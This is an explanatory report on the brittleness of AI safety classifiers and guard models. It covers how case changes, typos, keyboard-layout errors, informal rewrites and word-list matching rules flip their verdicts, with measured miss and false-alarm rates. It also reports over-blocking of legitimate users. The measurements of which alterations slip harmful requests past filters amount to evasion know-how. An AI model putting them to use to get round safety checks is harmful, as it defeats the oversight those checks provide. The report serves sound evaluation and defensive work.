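# Why AI safety classifiers change their verdict when only the wording changes

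## What safety classifiers do and what counts as a flip

A safety classifier is a program that labels text, an image or an action as safe or unsafe. Companies that run generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, use some classifiers to check what users send and others to check what the model produces. An unsafe label usually stops the exchange. The label should depend on what the content means, but it can also depend on surface form, which is how the content is written, including its capitals, spelling, word endings, phrasing, format and language. Surface-form brittleness is a change of verdict caused by a change of surface form alone, when the correct label stays the same.

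### One request, several classifiers

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how a certain toxin damages nerve cells. A prompt classifier labels the question. If the question passes, the model writes an answer, and an output classifier labels that. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filters around OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud service, the service returns an error and no answer if it filters the prompt. If it filters the answer, the user usually gets an empty response or, where the service streams text as the model writes it, one that breaks off partway. If the filter is down, the service sends the answer unchecked.

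Some systems chain several classifiers together. OpenAI describes two tiers in its system card (a public safety report) for the GPT-5.6 models of 2026. A fast classifier first checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The student's question would reach the reasoner because of its topic, but should pass there. For higher-risk uses, more classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and the system pauses the text while the reasoner checks it.

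In a chain of this kind, the reasoner can clear a harmless message that the fast classifier wrongly flags, but it can't catch a harmful message that the fast classifier wrongly passes, because it never receives it. OpenAI reduces this risk by running more than one topic classifier on some models and escalating the content if any of them flags it.

A flag does not always lead to a refusal. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models and may pass a blocked request to its next most capable model, so a changed verdict can change which model answers.

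### The main designs

The simplest design is a word list, which involves no machine learning and blocks any text containing a listed word or phrase. Providers still use word lists alongside learned classifiers, as Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* shows.

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers. Developers fine-tune a small encoder on examples labeled safe or unsafe until the numbers predict the label. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, reports that Amazon's service, Comprehend, uses models of this type based on the encoder BERT.

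Guard models are language models that developers train or prompt to act as safety classifiers. The guard model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (Alibaba's AAIG group, 2026) outputs a risk category as its first token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of that token is the score. It then generates an explanation only if the operator wants one. Other guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, receive a written policy along with the content. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform it.

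A probe is a small classifier that monitors a language model using its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model has already computed the activations, a probe needs very little extra compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

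An embedding-similarity filter blocks a new item if its embedding is too close to any stored embedding of forbidden content. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text or image so that similar contents get similar numbers.

Image classifiers perform the same task on pictures that encoders perform on text. Microsoft grades both pictures and text in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), with four levels of severity.

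### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most of the learned designs produce a score and then a verdict. This report treats the score as the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the content is unsafe. The threshold is the score at which the verdict switches from safe to unsafe.

Operators choose different thresholds for different uses. The tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* used 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses, so content that scores 0.7 counts as unsafe in a prompt but safe in a response. By default, Microsoft filters content of medium severity and above for text models, and of low severity and above for image models.

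The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that a classifier flags. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. OpenAI tested the whole GPT-5.6 monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones, so its false-negative rates were 5.2% and 19.4%.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of benign and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution, and it made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. How wide an operator can reasonably make the margin depends a good deal on how rare harmful requests are. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, a hundred times the number of harmful ones. This is presumably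 why Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic when they set their thresholds.

### Invariance

Write G(x) for the score that a classifier G gives to an input x, and label(G(x)) for the verdict once the threshold has been applied. Let x′ stand for a rewrite of x that keeps its meaning. The classifier is invariant at x if, for every such x′,

label(G(x′)) = label(G(x)).

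*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives essentially this definition for guard models, with a threshold of 0.5. A flip is any rewrite that changes the verdict.

The condition applies only to verdicts, so scores can change as long as they stay on the same side of the threshold. It also doesn't require accuracy, so a classifier that labelled everything safe would meet it while missing every harmful item. A flip does reveal an error, though, because the rewrite doesn't change the correct label. One of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if a tester doesn't know which.

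Calling a changed verdict a flip assumes that the rewrite preserves meaning, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. One machine-made paraphrase in Pinneri and Louizos's paper turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and one guard model's estimate that the text was safe rose from 0.21 to 0.90. But the second sentence lets authorised people in and the first does not, so it is unclear whether the classifier made a mistake.

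### Why the same change flips one verdict and leaves another alone

Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score, are a convenient scale for measuring how far a rewrite moves a score. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, higher scores have positive log-odds, and lower scores have negative log-odds. A simple probe computes log-odds directly. The probes in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which detect harmful sequences of actions by AI agents, add a constant to a weighted sum of activations to get the log-odds, then use the logistic function to convert them to a probability. When new wording changes the activations, the log-odds shift by the weighted sum of those changes.

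With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier flags a prompt that scores 0.62, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.49. A rewrite that lowers the log-odds by 0.98 brings them to −0.49, or a score of 0.38, and the prompt passes. The same shift lowers the log-odds of a prompt that scores 0.95 from 2.94 to 1.96, or a score of about 0.88, so the classifier still flags it. Whether a rewrite flips the verdict therefore depends on how far it moves the score and how close the original score was to the threshold.

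An operator therefore can't remove brittleness by moving the threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, the prompt that scored 0.62 passes in both versions and no longer flips. But a prompt that scores 0.90 now flips, because the same shift lowers its score to 0.77.

Pinneri and Louizos grouped responses by their starting score and counted those for which at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict. Their scale runs the other way, with 1 meaning safe. Among responses that started at 0.75 or above, fewer than 1% flipped in any of the six guard models they tested. Between 0.25 and 0.75, 24% to 83% flipped, roughly as expected, since these scores need a smaller shift to cross the threshold. Distance from the threshold gave little protection at the low end, where 36% to 75% of responses that started at 0.25 or below flipped, even though each needed a shift of at least 1.1 in log-odds. Some of the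 rates in that band are suspiciously round (50, 60 and 75%), which may mean that it held few responses, so the exact values are less reliable than the finding that such flips occur.

Shifts can be large. Pinneri and Louizos report that one guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The difference is about 4.3 in log-odds, more than four times the shift in the worked example, and it would cause an output classifier to block a refusal.

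Some systems have two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues, for example, accept the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and send everything in between to a language model, about 8% of cases in one configuration. A modest shift across either threshold changes which model gives the verdict, but the verdict flips only if the language model's differs from the probe's. For the probe alone to change the verdict from safe to unsafe, the score has to cross the whole middle band.

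### What brittleness is not

Two classifiers can disagree about a text because they enforce different policies. When Alibaba's group pooled training data from many public sources and relabelled it by one standard, some labels reversed, and the group dropped a portion of those samples, about 10% of the data. Its benchmark results also include Qwen3Guard, a guard model with a loose and a strict setting. On a set of prompts that OpenAI had labelled, the mid-sized version had an F1 score of 80.7 on the loose setting and 68.1 on the strict one. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were right, and 100 is perfect. On the multilingual prompts of the RTP-LX benchmark, the strict setting did better, scoring 81.9 against 46.2 for the loose one. The labels in the two sets evidently follow different standards of harm. Brittleness requires one classifier, one policy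 and two wordings, so these disagreements don't count as brittleness.

Verdicts can also change at random. A guard model that samples its answer can return different verdicts for identical text, and rounding differences between runs can move a score very close to the threshold across it. Testers estimate how often this happens by submitting the same text twice or by making a placebo change, such as adding a trailing space. Only flips beyond that rate count as evidence that the wording affected the verdict.

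Deliberate attack is harder to separate from natural variation, since an attacker may use the same rewrites that ordinary people produce by accident. The difference is that an attacker tries many wordings and keeps whichever works, while an ordinary person writes one, for reasons unrelated to the classifier. If a single rewrite of a harmful request slips through 1% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and attackers learn from failure, but it shows how a classifier can have a low natural flip rate and still resist attacks poorly.

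Feedback widens the gap further. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, often needed only hours to find ways past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards that worked across many requests. Its testers could see the classifiers' labels in real time and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, neither of which the public can see. Such results concern the worst wording a skilled adversary can find. Pinneri and Louizos study only natural variation, and argue that a classifier has to cope with it before it can withstand attacks.

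### Flips in both directions

When a classifier flips from safe to unsafe on a benign request, it blocks someone who has done nothing wrong. Microsoft advises developers who trigger its filter to modify the prompt and try again. That is sensible if the prompt asked for something harmful, but a user with a harmless prompt has to find a wording the classifier accepts by trial and error. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the safeguards on a later and more capable model, warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

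A flip from unsafe to safe on a harmful request lets the harm through, and usually nobody complains. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services they audited missed hate speech that avoided slurs and explicit group names. The services also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech. In these cases the wording was a misleading guide to the meaning, and the same groups could be exposed to hate speech and also have their own speech flagged.

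A single flip rate that pools both directions doesn't show which error a classifier makes more often, and the two errors are seldom equally harmful. Anthropic expected its biology classifiers on Fable 5 to block many legitimate users and accepted this on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A forum that filters insults might reasonably let more of them through to avoid blocking legitimate posts.

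## Capital letters and spelling

Changes to capitals and spelling are the smallest changes to a text's surface form, and they rarely make its meaning unclear. A request means the same in capitals as in lower case, and most readers don't notice a typo. However, a classifier turns the letters into numbers, and changing one letter can change many of the numbers that follow.

### From letters to a score

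Zhu, Tian and Kübler (2019), in *UM-IU@LING at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, describe how a BERT classifier of offensive tweets turns a tweet into a score. The software separates punctuation from words, removes invalid characters and converts every letter to lower case, a step that many other models leave out. It then splits the words into tokens from a fixed list, called the vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, which in this model is a row of 768 numbers. The model adds a vector for the token's position, and twelve layers then combine information from all the tokens. A final layer turns the vector of a special marker at the start of the text into the score.

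Capitals and typos first make a difference when the text is split into tokens. Many tokenizers (the programs that split text) build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Suppose a toy tokenizer has learned four joins, in the order e+r, p+a, p+er and pa+per. It turns "paper" into a single token. The misspelling "papre" contains no "er", so only the join p+a applies, leaving the four tokens pa, p, r and e. "PAPER" stays in five pieces because the tokenizer treats capital and small letters as different characters, so none of the joins apply.

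Real tokenizers learn tens of thousands of joins, including some for capitals. Powalski and Stanisławek (2020), in *UniCase*, show how the tokenizer of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, handles one harmless word:

| Form | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| acknowledgement | acknowledgement | 1 |
| Acknowledgement | A / cknowled / gement | 3 |
| ACKNOWLEDGEMENT | AC / KN / OW / LED / G / EMENT | 6 |

The tokenizer will usually split a misspelling of the word too, as it does "papre", because that string was rare in the text used to build its vocabulary. Very common words are not split. For example, "other", "Other" and "OTHER" are each a single token, but they are different tokens with separate vectors.

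A model learns a token's vector from the places where the token occurs in its training text. The token "acknowledgement" always stands for the same word, so its vector can represent the word's whole meaning. The piece "LED" in "ACKNOWLEDGEMENT" occurs in many unrelated words, so its vector carries very little meaning. The model has to work out the capitalized word's meaning from a sequence of six such pieces, and that sequence is rare in its training text.

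Powalski and Stanisławek measured the effect of capitals on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. A RoBERTa-type model averaged 82.87 on text in its original case and 82.31 on text in lower case, but only 77.19 on text in capitals. On judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, probably the task closest to safety labelling, its score fell from 94.04 to 89.11, even though the researchers had also put the task's training examples into capitals. They suspect that the causes are heavy splitting of words in capitals and a shortage of capitals in the pretraining text. Their own model, UniCase, splits a word the same way in each case and represents it by one vector for the word plus one for its case. It scored 83.07 on capitals, against 83.29 on ordinary text. UniCase changes both the splitting and the vectors, so the result can't show which matters more.

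Splitting is only part of the explanation. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, choosing typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. In three recent language models, the activations at the altered token turned by 43° to 56° on average, while their overall size barely changed. This is a large turn, given that the activations at the end of two different prompts differ by about 35° on average in one of the models.

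The angle by which the activations turn limits how much a simple probe's log-odds can change. If activations of length R turn by an angle θ, they move 2R sin(θ/2), and the log-odds can change by at most that distance times the length of the probe's weight vector. A 30° turn can shift the log-odds about three times as far as a 10° turn. The actual shift also depends on the direction of the turn, since movement at right angles to the weight vector doesn't change the log-odds.

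The effect of a typo also depends on where in the text the probe reads. It fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token of a message is fairly robust to a typo in the first sentence but much more sensitive to one in the last word. David and colleagues found that a letter typo ten tokens before the end rotated the final activations by 4.7°. Replacing a closing question mark with a full stop rotated them by 7.9°, and replacing it with a slash, which is on the same key on a US keyboard, rotated them by 26.4°.

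### Cased and uncased models

An uncased model converts text to lower case before splitting it into tokens, while a cased model keeps the capitals. Changing only the capitals can never flip an uncased model's verdict, because "PAPER" and "paper" become the same string and get the same score. However, lower-casing also removes whatever the capitals conveyed, such as the difference between "US" and "us", or between a calm sentence and a shouted one. It does not protect against misspellings.

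Early work on offensive tweets favoured uncased models, though on thin evidence. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of BERT by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive tweets. The uncased version scored 0.839 and the cased one 0.809. But the trial set had only 320 tweets, so the difference in accuracy, 87.2% against 85.0%, amounts to about seven tweets. Among the multilingual versions, the cased one did better because the uncased one failed to learn the task, for reasons that remained unclear.

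Uglow, Zlocha and Zmyslony (2019), in *An Exploration of State-of-the-art Methods for Offensive Language Detection*, also got their best results from an uncased BERT. They suggest that people on Twitter use capitals to show excitement, so capitals mostly add noise. This is plausible, but they also report converting all the tweets to lower case during preparation. If they did this for BERT too, the cased model never received any capitals, so it must have done worse for some other reason. One possible reason is that it had learned to associate names with capitals, which the tweets no longer had.

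Powalski and Stanisławek note that cased models had worked better for most other language tasks. The large language models that developers now use to build guard models also generally keep capitals. So it matters again how capitals affect a safety verdict, a question that did not arise with an uncased BERT.

### Eight alterations of the same Russian requests

Some of the most detailed figures on this question come from a Russian test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard model fine-tuned from Qwen3-0.6B on Russian and English text. The model outputs one token, "safe" or "unsafe", and its score compares how likely it is to output each word, with a threshold of 0.5. Nothing standardises the input first, so capitals and typos reach the tokenizer as typed.

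The test starts from 345 harmful and 450 benign requests, which the researchers paired by topic. For example, a harmful request about drugs has a benign counterpart about pharmacology. The pairing makes the test harder because a classifier that responded only to topic words would flag both. The researchers then produced eight altered versions of the requests.

| Version of the requests | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Alteration in training data? |
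|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all benign requests | 0.016 | 0.041 | – |
| Clean, only the requests later altered | 0.053 | 0.041 | – |
| All lower case | 0.033 | 0.046 | No |
| All capitals | 0.173 | 0.070 | No |
| Random case | 0.193 | 0.136 | Yes |
| Symbols inserted | 0.084 | 0.099 | Yes |
| Characters replaced by symbols | 0.127 | 0.122 | Yes |
| Transliteration into Latin letters | 0.131 | 0.081 | Yes |
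| Wrong keyboard layout | 0.262 | 0.125 | Yes |
| Informal rewrite | 0.107 | 0.307 | No |

Capitals roughly triple the guard's false-positive rate. On the 450 benign requests that the researchers altered, the guard flags 53 per 1,000 when the text is clean and 173 per 1,000 when it is in capitals. The headline figures suggest an elevenfold rise, from 16 to 173 per 1,000, because the clean figure covers all 4,234 benign requests, which are easier on average than the 450.

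The guard flags about 24 of the 450 benign requests when they are written normally and about 78 when they are in capitals. At least 54 verdicts, or 12% of the total, must have changed, and more did if any went from flagged to unflagged. The false-negative rates don't need this correction, because the clean and altered versions come from the same 345 harmful requests. Misses among those requests rose from about 14 to about 24.

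Some of this could be random variation. Oblakov and colleagues ran the same model on the same altered requests through two software setups, which gives a rough idea of how much. One setup produced 500 false alarms among 3,599 benign items and the other 475. Among 2,756 harmful items, they missed 339 and 354. These net differences are below one percentage point, although more individual verdicts may have changed and cancelled out. The 12-point rise in false alarms is far too large to be explained by this kind of variation. The 3-point rise in misses is less certain because it is based on ten requests.

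Putting requests in lower case did almost no harm to the guard's accuracy. Compared with ordinary case, false alarms fell from about 24 to 15 and misses rose from 14 to 16. On this test, an operator who lower-cased every request before it reached the guard would get these lower-case error rates for ordinary, all-capitals and random-case versions alike, because all three would become the same text.

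Random case led to more errors of both kinds than full capitals, even though the training data contained 6,163 examples of random case and none that the researchers had deliberately put into full capitals. Training on an alteration evidently doesn't guarantee good results on it. A likely reason for the difference is that people write whole words in capitals, so a tokenizer's vocabulary includes some capitalised pieces, whereas it splits words in random case into very small pieces. Oblakov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

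Text typed in the wrong keyboard layout caused the most false alarms. It imitates a Russian speaker who forgets to switch the keyboard from English, so each Russian letter comes out as the Latin letter or punctuation mark on the same key. The result contains no recognisable words in either language, and a guard can interpret it only by learning which characters share a key. Even after training on 3,548 examples, the guard flagged more than a quarter of the benign requests. Transliteration, which preserves the sounds of the words, caused half as many false alarms.

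Informal rewriting shows the opposite pattern, with comparatively few false alarms and by far the most misses. It changes the words as well as the letters, so it is more like paraphrasing than changing the spelling.

Every alteration except lower case raised both error rates compared with the same requests unaltered. The scores of some benign requests rose above the threshold and those of some harmful requests fell below it, so the two groups became harder to tell apart by score.

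### Other guards on the same requests

Oblakov and colleagues also ran fourteen other guard models on these requests. They pooled the eight alterations for this comparison, so the figures can't show the effect of capitals alone. The table gives results for their own model and for the three guard families they tested in more than one size.

| Guard model | False positives, clean → altered | False negatives, clean → altered |
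|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 2% → 13% | 5% → 13% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 7% → 12% | 14% → 21% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% → 4% | 9% → 18% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3% → 5% | 8% → 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 3% → 5% | 12% → 31% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 3% → 3% | 10% → 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9% → 13% | 32% → 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% → 8% | 43% → 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7% → 24% | 38% → 16% |

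Most of the guards missed more harmful requests when the text was altered, including the six not shown in the table, whose miss rates rose by 6 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3Guard 8B got modestly worse on both kinds of error but still had the best combined score of the fifteen on altered requests. It scored higher than HiveTraceGuard-Pro, whose developers built the test.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 moved the other way. It missed 38% of the harmful requests in clean form and only 16% in altered form, but its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 24%. The two Llama Guard 3 models show smaller shifts in the same direction. Altered text seems to push these guards' scores towards unsafe whatever the request is about. This is not better detection, since lowering the threshold on clean text would also reduce misses and increase false alarms. Treating garbled text as a warning sign has some merit because people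 do garble text to evade filters, but people who type badly on a phone also produce it.

An operator would find the problem harder to notice with YuFeng-XGuard 8B. Its misses doubled while its false alarms stayed at 3%, so users would have had no new reason to complain.

Within the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard families, larger models made fewer errors but were not consistently steadier. Misses rose by 7, 9 and 7 points in the three Qwen3Guard models, from smallest to largest, and by 19 points in the small YuFeng-XGuard model and 11 in the large one.

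These comparisons have weaknesses. The researchers built the test set themselves and used it to make decisions while developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which probably makes that model look better than it is. They ran each guard once and give no margins of error for the comparison. The clean and altered benign requests also differ in composition, which affects every guard in the table, so part of each rise in false positives may come from harder requests. The figures for misses are more reliable. A Polish benchmark, *PL-Guard* (2025), avoids the difference in composition by providing an altered copy of the same 900 test items, with typos, changed accents and errors typical of scanning software. Any difference in a guard's error rates between the two copies must come from the alterations or from random variation.

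### Misspellings in English

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of English text, introduced a suite of 29 tests for hate speech classifiers, five of which use hateful sentences with altered spelling. The researchers ran the suite on two uncased BERT classifiers, each fine-tuned on a different set of tweets, and on two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences each one caught.

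| Spelling change | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Spaces between words missing | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Spaces added between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Letters replaced by digits | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

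SiftNinja caught only 9% of all the hateful sentences in the suite, so its results are of little use for measuring the effect of spelling. With each test weighted by its size, Perspective caught about 76% of the hateful sentences with altered spelling and 95% of the others. The two BERT classifiers caught 57% and 47% of the altered sentences, compared with 83% and 73% of the others. These comparisons are rough because the other tests include slurs and veiled insults, which are difficult for different reasons.

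The BERT classifiers did worst when spaces separated the letters of a word. This fits the account of tokens given above, since the model receives a spaced-out word as single letters. Lower-casing the text does not help with this. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that their uncased classifier missed unusual spellings and variants of swear words. For example, it missed a tweet whose only offensive word was the single letter "F".

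These results are several years old, and newer language models handle misspelling in general much better. A review in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that transformer models from the BERT period struggled with corrupted text, while GPT-4 was nearly as resilient as humans. Tests of hate speech detection suggest a similar improvement. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used a version of the suite from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends most of the original tests to ten more languages. ChatGPT classified between 83.5% and 100% of cases with missing letters, missing spaces or added spaces correctly, depending on the language.

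That success is partly due to how the tests were designed. All the sentences with altered spelling are hateful, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score. ChatGPT did tend to flag too much. When a sentence quoted hate speech in order to condemn it, ChatGPT correctly labelled it as not hateful at most 41% of the time, and in one language only 1.4% of the time. A fair spelling test also needs misspelled benign text, which the Russian test includes.

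The most recent result for English shows that ordinary typos can still make a classifier miss many more malicious prompts. David and colleagues trained a simple probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets. They then added a few common slips to each test prompt, changing 3.3 characters on average. The slips included a typo in the last word, another earlier on, and a full stop in place of a question mark. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, the share of malicious prompts the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

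A language model judged that the user's intent was unchanged in 94.6% of a sample of altered prompts, which included both these slips and heavier typing errors. The remaining 5% or so could account for part of the loss, but probably not most of it, because the loss depended so much on which tokens the probe used. The probe that lost 12 points used only the final token, and most of the slips were near the end. A probe that averaged the activations of the last sixteen tokens lost less than one point on the same prompts. Averaging helped much less when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word. The sixteen-token probe then lost 4.5 points, and a more complex probe that averaged over the whole prompt lost 16.8.

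### Capitals alone in English

None of this work isolates the effect of capitals. HateCheck has no test for them, and its two BERT classifiers would have ignored them anyway. David and colleagues included a misplaced capital among their slips but never tested it separately. Hartmann and colleagues audited commercial moderation services with more than five million queries, but their experiment with altered sentences swapped the names of social groups and did not change case or spelling. There seems to be no published error rate for an English safety classifier on text that differs only in its capitals.

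The nearest evidence concerns general-purpose language models. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the case of letters in English reading and question-answering tests. They measured accuracy and attention, the weight a model gives each token when processing the others. Putting the passage that contained the answer in capitals increased attention to it, and accuracy rose by up to 9 points. Alternating capitals and small letters increased attention even more but lowered accuracy, by up to 14 points in Llama-3.1-8B. In two models that reason at length before answering, accuracy typically changed by less than half a point.

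Guard models built on such language models may well share this sensitivity. In the Russian test, too, mixed case did more harm than full capitals. If the result for reasoning models also holds for guards, those that reason before giving a verdict should be steadier than those that answer with a single token. But answering a question is a different task from scoring a request, and Dillitzer and colleagues used the known answers to choose which words to capitalise, something no ordinary user would do.

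Any estimate of the effect's size on English guards is therefore a guess. It could be smaller than in the Russian test, since language models usually train on far more English than Russian, including more text in capitals. A tester could easily measure it by submitting a set of English requests twice, once as written and once in capitals.

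## Plurals, word endings and single words

Adding an "s" to a noun usually changes a request's meaning very little. Whether it changes the verdict depends on the classifier's design. A word list follows a fixed matching rule, so anyone who knows the rule can predict which forms of a word the list will miss. With a learned classifier, which has no such rule, testers have to work out from its verdicts how much one word matters.

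### How word lists match words

Suppose an operator wants to block all talk of cats and puts "cat" on the list. The table shows what happens under seven rules. The chat platform Discord offers the first four to people who run communities there, and its *Auto Moderation* defines them. The innocent words come from Discord's advice to moderators, which warns against overly broad patterns.

| Rule | "cat" | "cats" | Innocent words it also blocks |
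|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the whole word | Blocked | Missed | None |
| Word begins with "cat" | Blocked | Blocked | catching, caterpillar |
| Word ends with "cat" | Blocked | Missed | bobcat, copycat |
| Substring: "cat" anywhere | Blocked | Blocked | All of the above, plus scathing and locate |
| Stemming | Blocked | Blocked | None of these |
| Lemmatization | Blocked | Blocked | None of these |
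| Phrase match on "black cat" | Blocked only after "black" | Missed | None |

Stemming cuts off word endings by rule, without a dictionary. The first step of the Porter stemmer, the best-known English method, turns "caresses" into "caress", "ponies" into "poni" and "cats" into "cat", according to teaching notes from Northern Illinois University. The filter then compares the stem with the stems of the words on its list. This works for "cat", but the same notes show that the stemmer reduces "organization" to "organ" and fails to match "analysis" with "analyses". In a more extreme example from the Stanford NLP Group, "operate", "operation", "operatives" and "operational" all become "oper". Merging so many words gives a filter fewer misses but more false alarms.

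Lemmatization looks up each word's dictionary form, or lemma, in a vocabulary. "Cat" and "cats" share a lemma, as do "analysis" and "analyses", but "organ" and "organization" have different lemmas. Lemmatization still ignores what a word means in its sentence. "Operating" is a form of "operate", so a list that blocked the lemma "operate" would also block a question about an operating system.

Commercial filters for generative AI seem to rely on the simpler rules. Amazon Web Services' *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that checks prompts and responses for exact matches. An operator can add up to 10,000 words or phrases of at most three words each. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes a filter in which the operator chooses, for each item, either an exact match or a regular expression, a pattern that can cover several forms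 of a word. This choice can determine whether a filter catches plurals. In naviking's *Regex for Discord Automod 101*, a volunteer's guide, "banana" as a banned word misses "I ate some bananas", but the same letters entered as a regular expression catch it, because the pattern matches anywhere in a word unless the operator marks where the word must begin and end.

Operators can therefore list every form of a word, or write a broad pattern and then exempt the harmless words it catches. Listing every form is manageable in English, where most nouns have only a singular and a plural, but takes much more work in Russian, where a noun can have up to twelve combinations of case and number.

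### Blocked words on image generators

The best-documented cases come from image generators in 2023 and 2024. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* describes a list of banned words that Midjourney openly acknowledged. Midjourney told a user that "abortion" was banned. The list also covered many terms for the female reproductive system, but not "liver" or "kidney". It blocked "gynecological exam" but allowed the British spelling, "gynaecological", which produced images of nudity and injury. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he was testing a replacement that would not rely on banned words.

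A few months later, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator refused to draw "Julius Caesar" but accepted "Caesar". It also refused "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Aurelius", according to 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?*. Even a harmless prompt like "Julius Caesar petting a cat" failed. Bing accepted other Roman emperors with more violent histories, such as Caligula and Nero.

A phrase list containing the two full names would produce this pattern. But Microsoft said only that its measured approach might block prompts that people don't perceive as harmful, and nobody outside the company established the cause. 404 Media also suggested that a surge of requests for the two men might have triggered a feature meant to detect abuse.

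In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tested more systematically, submitting 161 prompts, mostly about people who face social stigma, to Midjourney, DALL-E 3 (through Bing) and three image generators from Stability AI. About 24% of the 805 attempts met some form of moderation. All five generators refused every prompt that contained "nude" or a word derived from it, including a request for an image of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture.

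Midjourney and the Stability AI models were more likely to produce artistic nudity, such as new versions of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, when the prompt didn't contain "nude" or its derivatives. Riccio and colleagues infer that the prompt filters probably matched keywords. This is reasonable, since the systems refused the word in an innocent context and allowed similar pictures without it. But the prompts differed in more than one word, and the researchers tried each only once per model. They also don't report results for "nude" and its derivatives separately, so the audit doesn't show whether the filters used a list of word forms, stemming or substring matching.

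These examples are old, so they can't show how today's image generators treat the same prompts. However, *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes matching against a keyword dictionary as one of the main ways to filter image prompts.

### The words DALL-E 3 rejected

*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) examined which words were associated with refusals. The study gave thirteen queer artists access to DALL-E 3 for five weeks in early 2024 and logged 2,092 attempts to make an image. The system rejected 401 (19%). The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that gives each word a weight and predicts rejection from the sum of the weights, ignoring word order. The words most associated with rejection included "erotic", "police", "cop" and "female". Those most associated with acceptance included "safe", "officer" and "male".

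The individual weights are not very reliable. The model learned weights for 2,088 words from only 2,092 attempts, many of which were repeats; by the study's counts, there were 918 distinct prompts. "Banana", "condensed" and "milk" rank among the words most associated with rejection, presumably because someone kept resubmitting a few refused prompts that contained them.

DALL-E 3 rejected one artist's prompts when they consisted only of "cop" or "police", but accepted "police officer". A simple blocklist containing "police" would have rejected "police officer" too. The filter may instead have judged each prompt as a whole. The difference could also be due to chance, because participants found that the same prompt could pass on one attempt and fail on the next. The logs also don't separate refusals of the prompt from refusals of the finished picture.

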